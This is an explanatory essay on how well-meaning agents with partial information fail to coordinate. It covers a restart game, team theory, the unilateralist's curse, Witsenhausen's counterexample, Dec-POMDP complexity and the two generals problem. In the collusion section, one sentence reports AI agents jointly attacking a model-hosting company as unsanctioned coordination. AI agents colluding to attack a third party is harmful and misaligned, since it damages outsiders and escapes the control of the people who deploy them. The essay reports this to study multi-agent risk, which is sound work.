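# How cooperative agents with partial information about each other come into conflict

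## What a multi-agent failure is, and how one can occur without anyone erring

A multi-agent failure is a bad outcome that results from the combination of several agents' actions and that no single agent's action would have produced alone. An agent is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, an army or a computer program. Many such failures can easily be traced to an agent that was careless, greedy or badly instructed. The more puzzling ones occur among agents that mean well and reason soundly, because none of them sees enough of what the others know, intend or do. Economists study this problem in team theory, and computer scientists encounter it when they set several programs to work on one task.

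### Two agents and one restart

Suppose two copies of the same maintenance program watch a server. The server hangs, and both copies detect the fault at the same moment. They cannot see each other or exchange messages, and each must either restart the server or wait. One restart fixes the fault. If neither copy acts, the server stays down, and if both act, the overlapping restarts corrupt the data. The table gives the value of each outcome, which is the same for both copies.

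| | B restarts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A restarts** | −1 | 1 |
| **A waits** | 1 | 0 |

Game theorists call a situation a game if each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The numbers in the table are payoffs. A strategy is an agent's complete rule for acting, which may involve chance, such as "restart if a coin lands heads". Because both copies value every outcome equally, this is a common-interest game, in which agents can differ only in what they know and what they can do.

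The copies run the same code and see the same fault, so whatever rule one follows, the other follows too. "Always restart" corrupts the data every time, and "always wait" never fixes anything. That leaves chance. If each copy restarts with probability p, independently of the other, then exactly one restart happens with probability 2p(1 − p) and two happen with probability p². The expected payoff is

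U(p) = 2p(1 − p) − p² = 2p − 3p².

The slope of this curve, 2 − 6p, is zero at p = 1/3, so the best rule that both can follow is to restart with probability 1/3. This rule fixes the server with probability 4/9, leaves it down with probability 4/9 and corrupts the data with probability 1/9, so the expected payoff is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3.

If a designer had labelled one copy "primary" and told only that copy to restart, the payoff would have been 1 every time, with the same server and equally capable programs. The copies lose the other two thirds because they have no agreed way to tell themselves apart, not because they know different things or because one of them makes a mistake.

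Neither copy could do better by thinking harder. Suppose copy B restarts with probability 1/3. If copy A restarts, it expects 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. If A waits, it expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. Every mixture of the two also gives 1/3, so A cannot do better by changing its strategy alone, and the same holds for B. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own.

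This does not depend on the particular numbers. Economists have known since the 1970s that the best joint plan in a common-interest game is a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same holds for the best plan in which interchangeable agents all follow one rule, even if that plan is much worse than the best plan overall. If one agent could gain by switching alone to some other strategy, then every agent could follow a new shared rule of switching to it with a tiny probability. Nearly always at most one agent would switch, and when one did, the payoff would rise. The new rule would then be better than the original, which is impossible because the original was already the best shared rule.

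Their example has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Serving both groups is worth 2, and sending both taxis to the same group is worth 1. If the taxis must follow the same rule, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average. If one taxi has a permit only for the workplace and the other only for the homes, they serve both groups and get 2, so restricting what each agent may do improves the result for both.

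The equilibrium is also fragile. If copy A restarts with probability 1/3 + e and copy B with probability 1/3 − e, the expected payoff rises to 1/3 + 3e² for any nonzero e. The copies would do better by moving in opposite directions, but neither can arrange that by itself. Lacking roles does not always reduce the payoff by much. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose between three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. They earn 1 if all take *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes *b* while the rest take *c*, and nothing otherwise. When the bonus is small enough, the best shared rule is for all ten to take *a*, which earns almost as much as they could with assigned roles.

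Whoever installed two unlabelled copies in the restart case can fairly be said to have erred, but the error lies in the arrangement, and a flawless program in either position could not repair it. The restriction to a single shared rule is also realistic. Emmons and colleagues expect it to be common among AI systems that run the same source code or the same learned parameters. They expect this even when the systems start from different places, as long as the designer must write the rule before knowing which system will end up where.

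### Unseen actions and unknown goals

The two copies have imperfect information, which in game theory means that an agent does not see what others have done or are doing. Each copy knows exactly what the other wants and which rule it follows, and lacks only the result of the other's draw. Bridge players are in a similar position, since they know what everyone at the table is trying to achieve but cannot see all the cards. People often describe the copies' situation as "incomplete information about each other's actions", but in game theory incomplete information means not knowing others' goals, costs or beliefs. An agent can have incomplete information even when it sees every action, as in a negotiation where every move is public but nobody knows what the other side would settle for.

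Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) brought the latter kind of ignorance into game theory. According to the economics reference site Econlib, his method treats each player as one of several "types". A type determines the player's preferences and the probabilities it assigns to the other players' types, and each player chooses a strategy for every type it might be. Harsanyi showed that every game with incomplete information has an equivalent game with complete information.

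The restart game can be extended by giving each copy an even chance of being busy with a job that it would have to abandon to carry out a restart. The loss would be so great that a busy copy always waits. Each copy knows only whether it is busy itself. In Harsanyi's version, chance tosses a coin for each copy before the game starts and shows the result to that copy alone. Each copy's uncertainty about what the other would lose by restarting thus becomes uncertainty about a coin toss with known odds. A free copy should now restart with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, because the other copy's overall chance of restarting is then 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, which restores the earlier balance.

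The conversion is probably why people confuse incomplete and imperfect information in ordinary use. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, tells his students that game trees cannot represent incomplete information directly, so the analyst must first turn it into imperfect information. The two then look alike on paper, but they still need different remedies. A lock that shows whether someone has already begun a restart would completely solve the original problem, but a government could not use one to learn whether its neighbour's new missiles are for defence.

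### What "cooperative" can mean

The word "cooperative" hides a similar ambiguity, and arguments about well-meaning agents often slide between its meanings.

In the strictest sense, cooperative agents share one goal, as the two copies do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, require the agents to rank outcomes identically. Two contestants who want the same prize have opposed interests, since only one of them can win. Members of a team that wins or loses as a whole have a common interest, though Hammond and colleagues point out that this is an idealisation for people, because team-mates may also care about who scores the winning point. Programs can come closer to the ideal, especially when one person or firm deploys several of them on a single task.

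In a looser sense, agents are cooperative if their goals differ but are compatible, meaning that some joint plan meets them all or strikes a reasonable compromise. Two drivers on the same road have different destinations, but both strongly want to avoid a collision. Such agents can miss a good plan for the same reasons as agents that share a single goal, and they must also decide which compromise to adopt.

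In the remaining sense, which concerns conduct more than goals, a cooperative agent is willing to cooperate if others do. Imagine two fishing crews on one lake. If both hold back, each earns 3, and if both overfish, each earns 1. If only one overfishes, it earns 2 and the other earns 0. A crew does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one half, and to overfish if it thinks the chance is below one half. Both crews prefer that both hold back, so "cooperative" accurately describes their preferences. But we can't predict from this what they will do, because they may both overfish and earn 1 each if neither trusts the other enough.

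### Conflict without intent

Agents are in conflict when they block, damage or undo each other's work, whether or not any of them intends harm. The double restart is a conflict by this definition, even though both copies wanted the same thing. It is also miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals choose actions that do not fit together. Miscoordination can occur without conflict, as when both copies wait and nothing is damaged.

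Defining conflict by its effects is practical for programs, because a log records what a program did but little about what it intended. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, explaining that words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" refer to patterns of behaviour and their effects and don't imply human-like intent. The disadvantage is that "conflict" then covers both accident and sabotage, so the cause has to be determined separately.

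The prisoner's dilemma looks from outside just like the trouble on the lake, but it has a different cause. The lake becomes a prisoner's dilemma if a crew that overfishes alone earns 4 instead of 2. Each crew then earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does: 4 against 3 if the other holds back, and 1 against 0 if it does not. In the earlier version, proof that the other crew was holding back would have given each crew reason to do the same, and both would have earned 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a crew with that proof learns only that it can safely take advantage of the other. The failure does not come from partial information, because full information does not remove the incentive to defect.

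Some decision theorists dispute this for near-identical agents. Hammond and colleagues report the argument that an agent playing a single round against a near-copy of itself may reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. If this is sound, two copies can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The argument doesn't help in the restart game, where the trouble arises because both agents are certain to follow the same rule.

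It can be hard to tell whether partial information caused a real failure. Reid and colleagues describe an organisation whose agents share a fixed daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent uses the service whenever that advances its own task, the allowance runs out early, and every task stalls. Partial information caused the failure if the agents would have rationed their calls on seeing the running total, but if they would have carried on regardless, the case belongs with the prisoner's dilemma. Reid and colleagues assume the agents would have carried on, since no agent in their example has an incentive to conserve.

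Ordinary error by a single agent also falls outside the class. If one copy restarts a healthy server, the harm doesn't require a second agent, and Hammond and colleagues exclude from their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. The classification is less clear when one agent's mistake spreads to others, because the spread involves several agents but the original error does not. Reid and colleagues report a study of a chain of three agents (one planned, one carried out the plan, one criticised the result) in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

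In collusion, agents cooperate successfully, but someone else has good reason not to want them to, as when sellers keep prices up together. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an example, which Anderson classes as unsanctioned coordination in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. An attack by an outsider is different because the attacker wants to cause harm, and giving it better information would make the harm worse.

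### How existing classifications divide the field

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim 2019, first circulated in 2018) gave one of the earlier AI-focused classifications of multi-agent failure. It defines such a failure from the point of view of the agent that suffers it, as a case where other agents' actions lead an agent that could have done well to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. This can happen with or without malice. Three of the paper's five kinds of failure involve an opponent who exploits a victim by playing on weaknesses in its model of the world, feeding it false or filtered evidence, or taking control of the system it runs on. The failures of well-meaning agents fall under the other two, which Manheim calls accidental steering and coordination failure.

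Accidental steering occurs when several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. In the version closest to the restart game, each agent i controls one quantity, xᵢ, and sees only its own. The shared result improves with the sum of these quantities up to a threshold T and collapses beyond it:

G = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T.

Say that T is 10 and each of three agents contributes 4. Any two of them would produce a + 8, but all three produce a − 12, even though no agent's contribution would have been harmful by itself. The restart game has the same structure, with a threshold of one restart. Manheim remarks that even collaborating agents have no obvious way to stay below the threshold if they cannot see one another's contributions. His real-world example is fishing in several regions at once, where each fleet sees only its local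 catch while the whole fish population nears collapse, although he adds that fleets are usually selfish as well.

In a coordination failure, agents "clash despite having potentially compatible goals". Manheim models this as a contest for a fixed resource, in which each agent's share equals its bid divided by the sum of all bids. Suppose two agents each have 10 units of money. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 units left to exploit it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 units left. He argues that such waste can occur even when all the agents have the same reward function, and compares it to scientists spending so much effort on winning grants that they have little left for research.

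Manheim attributes all five kinds to agents' models not fully accounting for the behaviour of other agents. That seems too strong. In the restart game each copy has an exactly correct model of the other, including the probability of 1/3, and the data still gets corrupted one time in nine. The claim could be defended by requiring a full account to include the result of the other's draw. But then "an inadequate model" would mean any lack of information, even information that better modelling could not supply.

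Hammond and colleagues instead classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same or very nearly the same objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives partly differ. Collusion is cooperation where competition was wanted. They measure miscoordination by how far the agents fall short of the best possible result. The two copies therefore miscoordinate by 2/3 of a unit even though each follows the best rule open to it, so calling this miscoordination doesn't imply that either is at fault. They also define conflict by outcome, as any result that could have been better for some agent without being worse for another. This definition covers wars and lawsuits, as well as the unintended exhaustion of a fishery.

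Like the definition of conflict by effects, Hammond and colleagues' definition leaves intent aside. But they reserve the word for agents with differing goals, so they would not apply it to the double restart. Their category of conflict includes both the prisoner's dilemma and failures that better information would have prevented. Failures due to partial information therefore include most of what they call miscoordination and some of what they call conflict. They list information asymmetries separately, as a risk factor that can lead to either.

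They expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. If agents have identical preferences, one can announce its plan, since it has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. They make exceptions for decisions that leave no time to communicate and for settings where communicating takes too many resources, as it does for the two copies at the hung server. They warn that conflict and collusion, however, may get worse as capabilities grow.

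The framework by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, starts from the messages agents send each other. It divides deployments of AI agents by who governs them: a single organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. Within a single organisation, miscoordination appears at handoffs, where one agent misinterprets the context another agent held and acts on the mistake. In one example, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney without naming a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The definition is nearly the same between organisations, but miscoordination can also arise there because a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different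 things to each organisation, even when both use the same form.

This idea is broader than that of Hammond and colleagues in that it counts a sender that gives out false information as a source of miscoordination, and so includes plain error by one agent. It is also narrower, because it has no clear place for two programs that exchange no messages and so have none to misread. The entry in the framework that fits them best is listed among the obstacles to assigning responsibility. Reid and colleagues call it diffuse causation, meaning harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, so that an investigator who goes through the logs finds no single decisive step.

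## One goal, separate information: what a team loses when each member decides alone

A group's loss can be measured even if no single step was decisive. The economic theory of teams compares the group's result with what the same members could have achieved with shared information or a better plan. Marschak (1955) introduced the subject in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* as a first step towards a mathematical study of organisations. He began with teams, a particularly simple kind of organisation in which every member wants the same thing, but each controls a different decision and may know different facts.

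Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, states the general problem. Nobody knows the true state of the world, θ, but everybody agrees on how likely each possibility is. Member i will observe something about it, yᵢ, and must then act. Before anyone observes anything, the team chooses a rule γᵢ for each member, which fixes an action for every observation that member might make. The team wants the rules that maximise

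E[u(θ, γ₁(y₁), …, γₙ(yₙ))],

where u is the payoff that all members share and E is the average over everything that chance decides. Rule γᵢ can depend on yᵢ and on nothing else, a condition that Arrow calls informational feasibility. The information structure, which specifies who knows what at the moment of acting, is therefore part of the problem. Earlier models of decentralised planning mostly ended with the centre knowing everything relevant, so it hardly mattered who decided. In a team, the members still know different things when they act.

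### Plans that no member can improve alone

In Arrow's example, several managers each divide a resource between joint production and a separate use. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose one workshop makes frames and another makes wheels. A frame and a wheel together are worth 1, and either is worth 1/4 if sold separately. Each workshop's stock is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each manager sees only her own. She must decide how much to send to assembly, where an unmatched part is worth nothing.

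If both managers knew both stocks, each would send the smaller of the two amounts, and together they would earn 41.7 on average. Selling everything separately would earn them 25. Arrow proves that without shared information, the managers do best if each sends her whole stock up to the same cap, c, and keeps the rest. Raising the cap slightly above c yields another finished product only if both workshops have more than c in stock, which has probability (1 − c/100)². It also costs 1/4 for each workshop that has more than c, or ½(1 − c/100) on average. The expected gain and cost are equal at c = 50, and the managers then earn 35.4.

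Team theorists call a plan person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The best plan is always person-by-person optimal, but a worse one can be too, as in the restart game. In the workshops, this is true of every common cap from 0 to 75. If the wheel manager sends nothing, any frame sent to assembly is wasted, so the frame manager is right to send nothing too, and vice versa. Both managers can stay at 25 indefinitely, each correctly believing that she can't improve the result alone.

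The trouble here comes from the sharp kink in the payoff, where an extra part suddenly becomes worthless. Radner showed in a 1962 paper, which had circulated in 1955 as Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems*, that this trouble disappears in a class of problems whose costs are smooth and strictly convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. In those problems, only the best plan is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can improve it by changing their own part alone. Many practical problems lack this shape. Emmons and colleagues point out that if training leaves several programs with a mediocre shared rule that small changes cannot improve, a designer must retrain at least two of the programs together to do better.

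### Three losses in one example

In the workshops, each part's usefulness depends on what the other manager sends, but a team can also lose a great deal when any one member can act for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of scientists who accidentally create an air-transmissible form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Although all of them want what is best for everyone, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken.

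Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. In their model, each agent's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. An action with a true value of −1 looks worthwhile to a given agent only 16% of the time, but at least one of four agents will favour it about half the time. The individual estimates are not biased upwards, and their average becomes more accurate as the group grows. But the highest estimate moves further above the true value, and it determines whether anyone acts.

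A simpler version makes it possible to calculate each part of the loss. Each of five agents can trigger an irreversible act, which is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If nobody triggers it the payoff is 0, and a second trigger changes nothing. Each agent privately receives a signal, "good" or "bad", which is correct with probability 0.8 independently of the other signals. Any plan then has the expected payoff

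½ × P(act happens | beneficial) − ½ × P(act happens | harmful).

Suppose first that the agents pool their signals. All signals are equally reliable, so the best decision is to act if at least three are good. When the act is beneficial, at least three are good with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942. When it is harmful, at least three are good with probability 0.058. The expected payoff is ½(0.942 − 0.058) = 0.442.

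Now suppose the agents cannot share signals but have agreed on a plan beforehand. If k of them act on a good signal and the others never act, the payoff is ½(0.8ᵏ − 0.2ᵏ). This is 0.300 for one agent, 0.300 for two, 0.252 for three, 0.204 for four and 0.164 for five. Rules that trigger the act on a bad signal do worse, and a plan that uses chance only averages the payoffs of plans that do not. The best possible payoff is therefore 0.300, which the agents can get by naming one of them to decide. A second active agent adds nothing because its decision matters only when the first has seen a bad signal, and one good and one bad signal cancel out. A third lowers the payoff because its good signal matters only when the other two have seen bad ones.

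Without a prior agreement, nobody has been named, and agents in the same position must all follow the same rule. Let each act on a good signal with probability r and never on a bad one. The payoff is

U(r) = ½[(1 − 0.2r)⁵ − (1 − 0.8r)⁵].

Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − 0.2r)⁴ = 4(1 − 0.8r)⁴. Taking fourth roots gives 1 − 0.2r = √2(1 − 0.8r), so r is about 0.44 and the payoff is 0.258. If each agent acts on its own best judgement, r is 1 and the payoff is 0.164.

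| Plan | Act happens if beneficial | Act happens if harmful | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all five signals | 0.942 | 0.058 | 0.442 |
| One named agent decides | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| All follow the best identical rule | 0.889 | 0.372 | 0.258 |
| All act on their own judgement | 0.9997 | 0.672 | 0.164 |

The loss from dispersed information is the gap between the best result with all information pooled and the best result under a plan agreed beforehand, in which each agent uses only what it knows. Here that gap is 0.142. If there is no such plan and agents in the same position must follow the same rule, the best possible result falls by a further 0.042, which is the loss from missing agreement. The loss from agent error is the gap between that lower result and what the agents actually achieve. For agents that act on their own judgement, it is 0.095, calculated from unrounded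 figures.

About half of the total shortfall therefore comes from the agents having separate signals, and they could not avoid that part by choosing better. These proportions are specific to the example. If signals also show how strong the evidence is, agents can act only on strong evidence instead of relying on chance. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when both the true value and the errors follow standard normal distributions, each agent in a group of two should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each agent in a group of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. In their five-agent case, a shared threshold does slightly better than leaving the decision to one arbitrary member, so naming one agent is not always the best plan to agree on.

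The best shared rule fairly often involves chance, at least in artificial games. Emmons and colleagues generated games with random payoffs for two to five players. Depending on the size of the game, the best shared rule they found involved chance in 36% to 60% of cases. It never did in games designed to reward everyone for choosing the same action. Random payoffs are a poor guide to real tasks, so these percentages show mainly that the restart example was not an isolated case.

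The measure leaves out the cost of providing information. Arrow notes that full information always gives a higher expected payoff in his model, but that the gain has to be weighed against this cost. If pooling the signals would cost 0.2, the team would do better to accept the loss of 0.142. The loss from agent error can also be negative, because unplanned differences between agents can help the team. If four of the five agents happened to be too timid ever to act, the remaining one would in effect become the named agent, and the team would earn 0.300, more than the best identical rule allows.

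### Is it a mistake to act on one's own judgement?

The last 0.095 is an error only if the agents could have known better. An agent with a good signal is right to believe that the act has an 80% chance of being beneficial. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies a 1998 voting model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer, argues that the mistake is in going from this belief to the act.

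An agent's choice matters only if nobody else triggers the act. Suppose the other four act whenever they see a good signal. If they all stay silent, all four must have seen bad signals. In that case the probability that the act is beneficial, given one good signal and four bad ones, is

(0.8 × 0.2⁴) / (0.8 × 0.2⁴ + 0.2 × 0.8⁴) = 1/65,

or about 1.5%. The agent should therefore stay silent too, even though it has not seen anyone else's signal. By doing so it raises the team's payoff from 0.164 to 0.204. For everyone to act on their own judgement is thus not even person-by-person optimal.

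But if all five agents follow this argument and always stay silent, their silence reveals nothing about their signals, and an agent with a good signal should act after all. The essay's answer is for each agent to act on a good signal only with some probability. When the others act on 44% of their good signals, their joint silence lowers the probability that the act is beneficial from 80% to 50%, so an agent with a good signal is indifferent between acting and waiting.

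Ten years before Emmons and colleagues published their more general result, Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that the best rule for all the agents to share is an equilibrium in this kind of situation.

Even if its agents reason carefully, a large team can't make full use of its signals when each agent decides alone. As the team grows, its payoff approaches 0.5, the value of knowing the truth, if the agents pool their signals, and stays at 0.300 if one named agent decides. If the agents each act on their own judgement, the payoff approaches 0, because somebody almost always sees a good signal whether or not the act is beneficial. If they all follow the best identical rule, the payoff approaches about 0.236 by the essay's formulas. They still trigger a harmful act 37% of the time and miss a beneficial one 16%.

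To do this calculation, an agent must know that others can act and have some idea of how many there are, how reliable their signals are and which rule they follow. Bostrom and colleagues note that it doesn't need to be able to identify them. An agent that doesn't know the others exist makes no mistake by acting on a probability of 80%. It doesn't know the information structure, which team theory assumes everybody knows. The 0.095 is therefore an error for agents that understand their situation, but is better described as a further loss of information for agents that don't.

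Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out such reasoning, partly because the values at stake in real decisions are seldom easy to quantify. The essay makes a more hopeful case, citing two studies. In a laboratory study of juries by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), individuals took into account when their votes would matter, although the theory predicted group verdicts less well. In a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), firms bid quite rationally. However, a scientist with a dangerous discovery may face the decision only once, and so lack a regular bidder's chance to learn from losses.

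Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest norms that require less calculation. Members could let the tallest member decide, which in the five-agent example earns the same 0.300 as naming any other member. They could also take a majority vote, which here earns the full 0.442 because the votes reveal all the signals. Bostrom and colleagues recognise the objection that people who ignored their peers have done many valuable things. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it.

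They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that a tendency to act alone can offset excessive deference. The five-agent example supports the second point. Agents that were too timid to act on more than half of their good signals would reach about 0.258 by temperament alone, and advice to be more cautious would make them do worse.

The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action. If all five agents must consent and each does so only on a good signal, the payoff is ½(0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵), again 0.164. The team rarely does harm but misses about two thirds of its good opportunities.

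### When an action is also a signal

So far, no agent's action has affected what another observes. If one agent acts first and another sees the result, the first agent's action can also convey information. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed how much this changes the problem, using an example with only two controllers and a common cost.

An object starts at a random position x₀, which is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and can move the object by u₁ to x₁ = x₀ + u₁, but moving it is costly. The second controller can then correct the position for free, but sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. It chooses a correction u₂, and the team pays for the distance that remains. The two controllers want to minimise the average of

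0.04u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)².

The costs are quadratic and the random quantities are normally distributed. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's result that, when all members act on fixed observations, at least one best plan for such a problem is linear, meaning that each member multiplies what it observes by a constant. It was natural to expect a linear plan to be best here too. The best linear plan has an average cost of 0.96. In that plan, the first controller hardly moves the object, and the second corrects for slightly less than the position it reads.

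In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the object to +5 if it starts on the positive side and to −5 if it starts on the negative side. These moves cost 0.40 on average. The second controller then only has to distinguish two positions that are ten standard deviations of noise apart. It almost never confuses them, so the total cost stays at about 0.40, less than half that of the best linear plan. Numerical searches later found rules with more steps that cost even less.

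The linear plan is person-by-person optimal, meaning that neither controller can lower the cost by changing only its own rule. If the first controller switched to the two positions while the second kept its linear rule, the cost would rise to about 1.37. To get the improvement, the controllers must agree beforehand on what the positions mean. If the second controller could see x₀, the first could do nothing, the second could cancel the position exactly, and the cost would be zero. The entire cost of even the best plan therefore comes from the controllers having different information.

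### How hard it is to find the best plan

Most tasks involve many such steps. The standard model for them is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to Dec-POMDP. It consists of

- a set of agents and a set of possible states of the world;
- the actions available to each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
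- a reward for each step, which all agents share;
- the probability of each private observation that an agent may receive;
- the starting probabilities and the number of steps.

An agent's rule specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might have received so far. As in team theory, the aim is to choose all the rules together before the task begins, to maximize the expected total reward. A one-step team problem is the simplest case.

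The number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. If an agent has two actions and two possible observations at each step, its rule for five steps must cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ possible rules, about two billion. Two agents have 2⁶² joint plans, more than four billion billion. In a problem this small, checking whether one agent could improve a given plan by changing only its own rule takes little time, but a plan that passes this check may still not be the best.

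Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000) that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. They showed that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint plan whose expected reward reaches a given target is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents and no more steps than states. This means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

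It follows that no algorithm can answer the question for every Dec-POMDP in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. This is proven, whereas the similar conclusion for many other hard problems depends on an unproved conjecture. Much of the difficulty comes from the separation of information. The problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state, although a single agent with all those observations could find its best plan efficiently. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that even one-step problems are NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all of them would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient method.

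This makes the three losses harder to measure in practice. In the five-agent example, comparing a short list of plans was enough to find the best one, but for a long task, the best plan's result may be unknown. A team may then perform poorly even though its members followed their plan without a mistake and its designer could not feasibly have improved it.

The result concerns the worst case, however, and many practical problems are much easier. *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) reviews several decades of work in which agents managed with little communication and simple rules. In one study, Xuan and Lesser calculated a plan in which each agent reported its state at every step, then looked for reports to remove. In examples with two agents, many reports made no difference to the outcome. When the agents instead guessed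 each other's likely state, they could skip a large share of the messages and lose only a little performance.

Lesser and Corkill suggest that agents in most situations depend on one another less than a full description of the problem implies. Simple methods that consider only the main interactions, and replan when something goes wrong, usually do quite well. More elaborate coordination helps mainly at intermediate workloads and when the agents' behaviour is predictable enough to plan around. Sometimes agents do better by responding less to one another. In early work by Brooks and Lesser on traffic lights that adjusted to their neighbours, every light was reacting to settings that the others were changing at the same moment, so limiting how much a light could change at once improved performance.

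Much of this evidence comes from Lesser's research group, and one observation rests on a private communication. Lesser and Corkill say that no formal theory yet explains why the simple methods work. They also rely on the fact that most bad coordination decisions do no severe harm, which is not true of an irreversible act that any one of five agents can trigger. Bostrom and colleagues warn that even when an act is reversible, agents who disagree about its value may waste effort repeatedly doing and undoing it.

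## Why exchanging messages may not be enough

Agents that hold different information can do better by sharing it. The five agents with private signals could have raised their payoff from 0.300 to 0.442 by sharing those signals, and one maintenance program could have told the other to leave the server alone. But communication can fail even among agents with no reason to deceive one another. If messages sometimes go missing, a sender can't be sure what the others now know. Even if every message arrives, an agent may not mention the fact that should settle the matter, or the others may give it too little weight.

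### The two generals

Computer scientists know the trouble with lost messages as the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. If both divisions attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have made no plan, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

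Suppose General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A does not know that it has arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation has arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A must therefore confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No number of confirmations is enough, and the proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive. If none arrives, B knows nothing of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but that some procedure has the generals attack after k + 1 arrive. Whoever sent the last of these messages attacks without learning whether it arrived, and so would also attack if that message and any later ones were lost. The procedure guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, so the other general must then attack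 too. But both would then be attacking after only k delivered messages, which contradicts the assumption.

In Halpern and Moses's story, the messenger gets through every time, but the generals still cannot attack, because neither can tell from what he has seen whether the other will attack too. *Common knowledge revisited* states as a theorem that under any procedure that rules out a lone attack, neither general ever attacks. They would need no messages if they had agreed before parting to attack at dawn whatever happened. The problem arises when the right action depends on something that only one of them learned after they parted.

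### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses illustrate the difference with a puzzle about muddy children.

In the smallest interesting case, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father repeatedly asks each of them whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. Both already know that at least one of them is muddy, yet they keep answering "no" forever. As far as Alice can tell, she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and still say "no". The same is true for Bob, so neither learns anything from the other's answer.

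Now suppose the father first announces to both of them that at least one is muddy. They still answer "no" to his first question, but this time Alice can learn from Bob's answer. If she were clean, Bob would have known that he was the muddy one and said "yes". So she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about himself, and both answer "yes" to the second question.

The children already knew what the father announced about the mud. The announcement worked because each child saw the other hear it, so Alice learned that Bob knew it too. Telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped.

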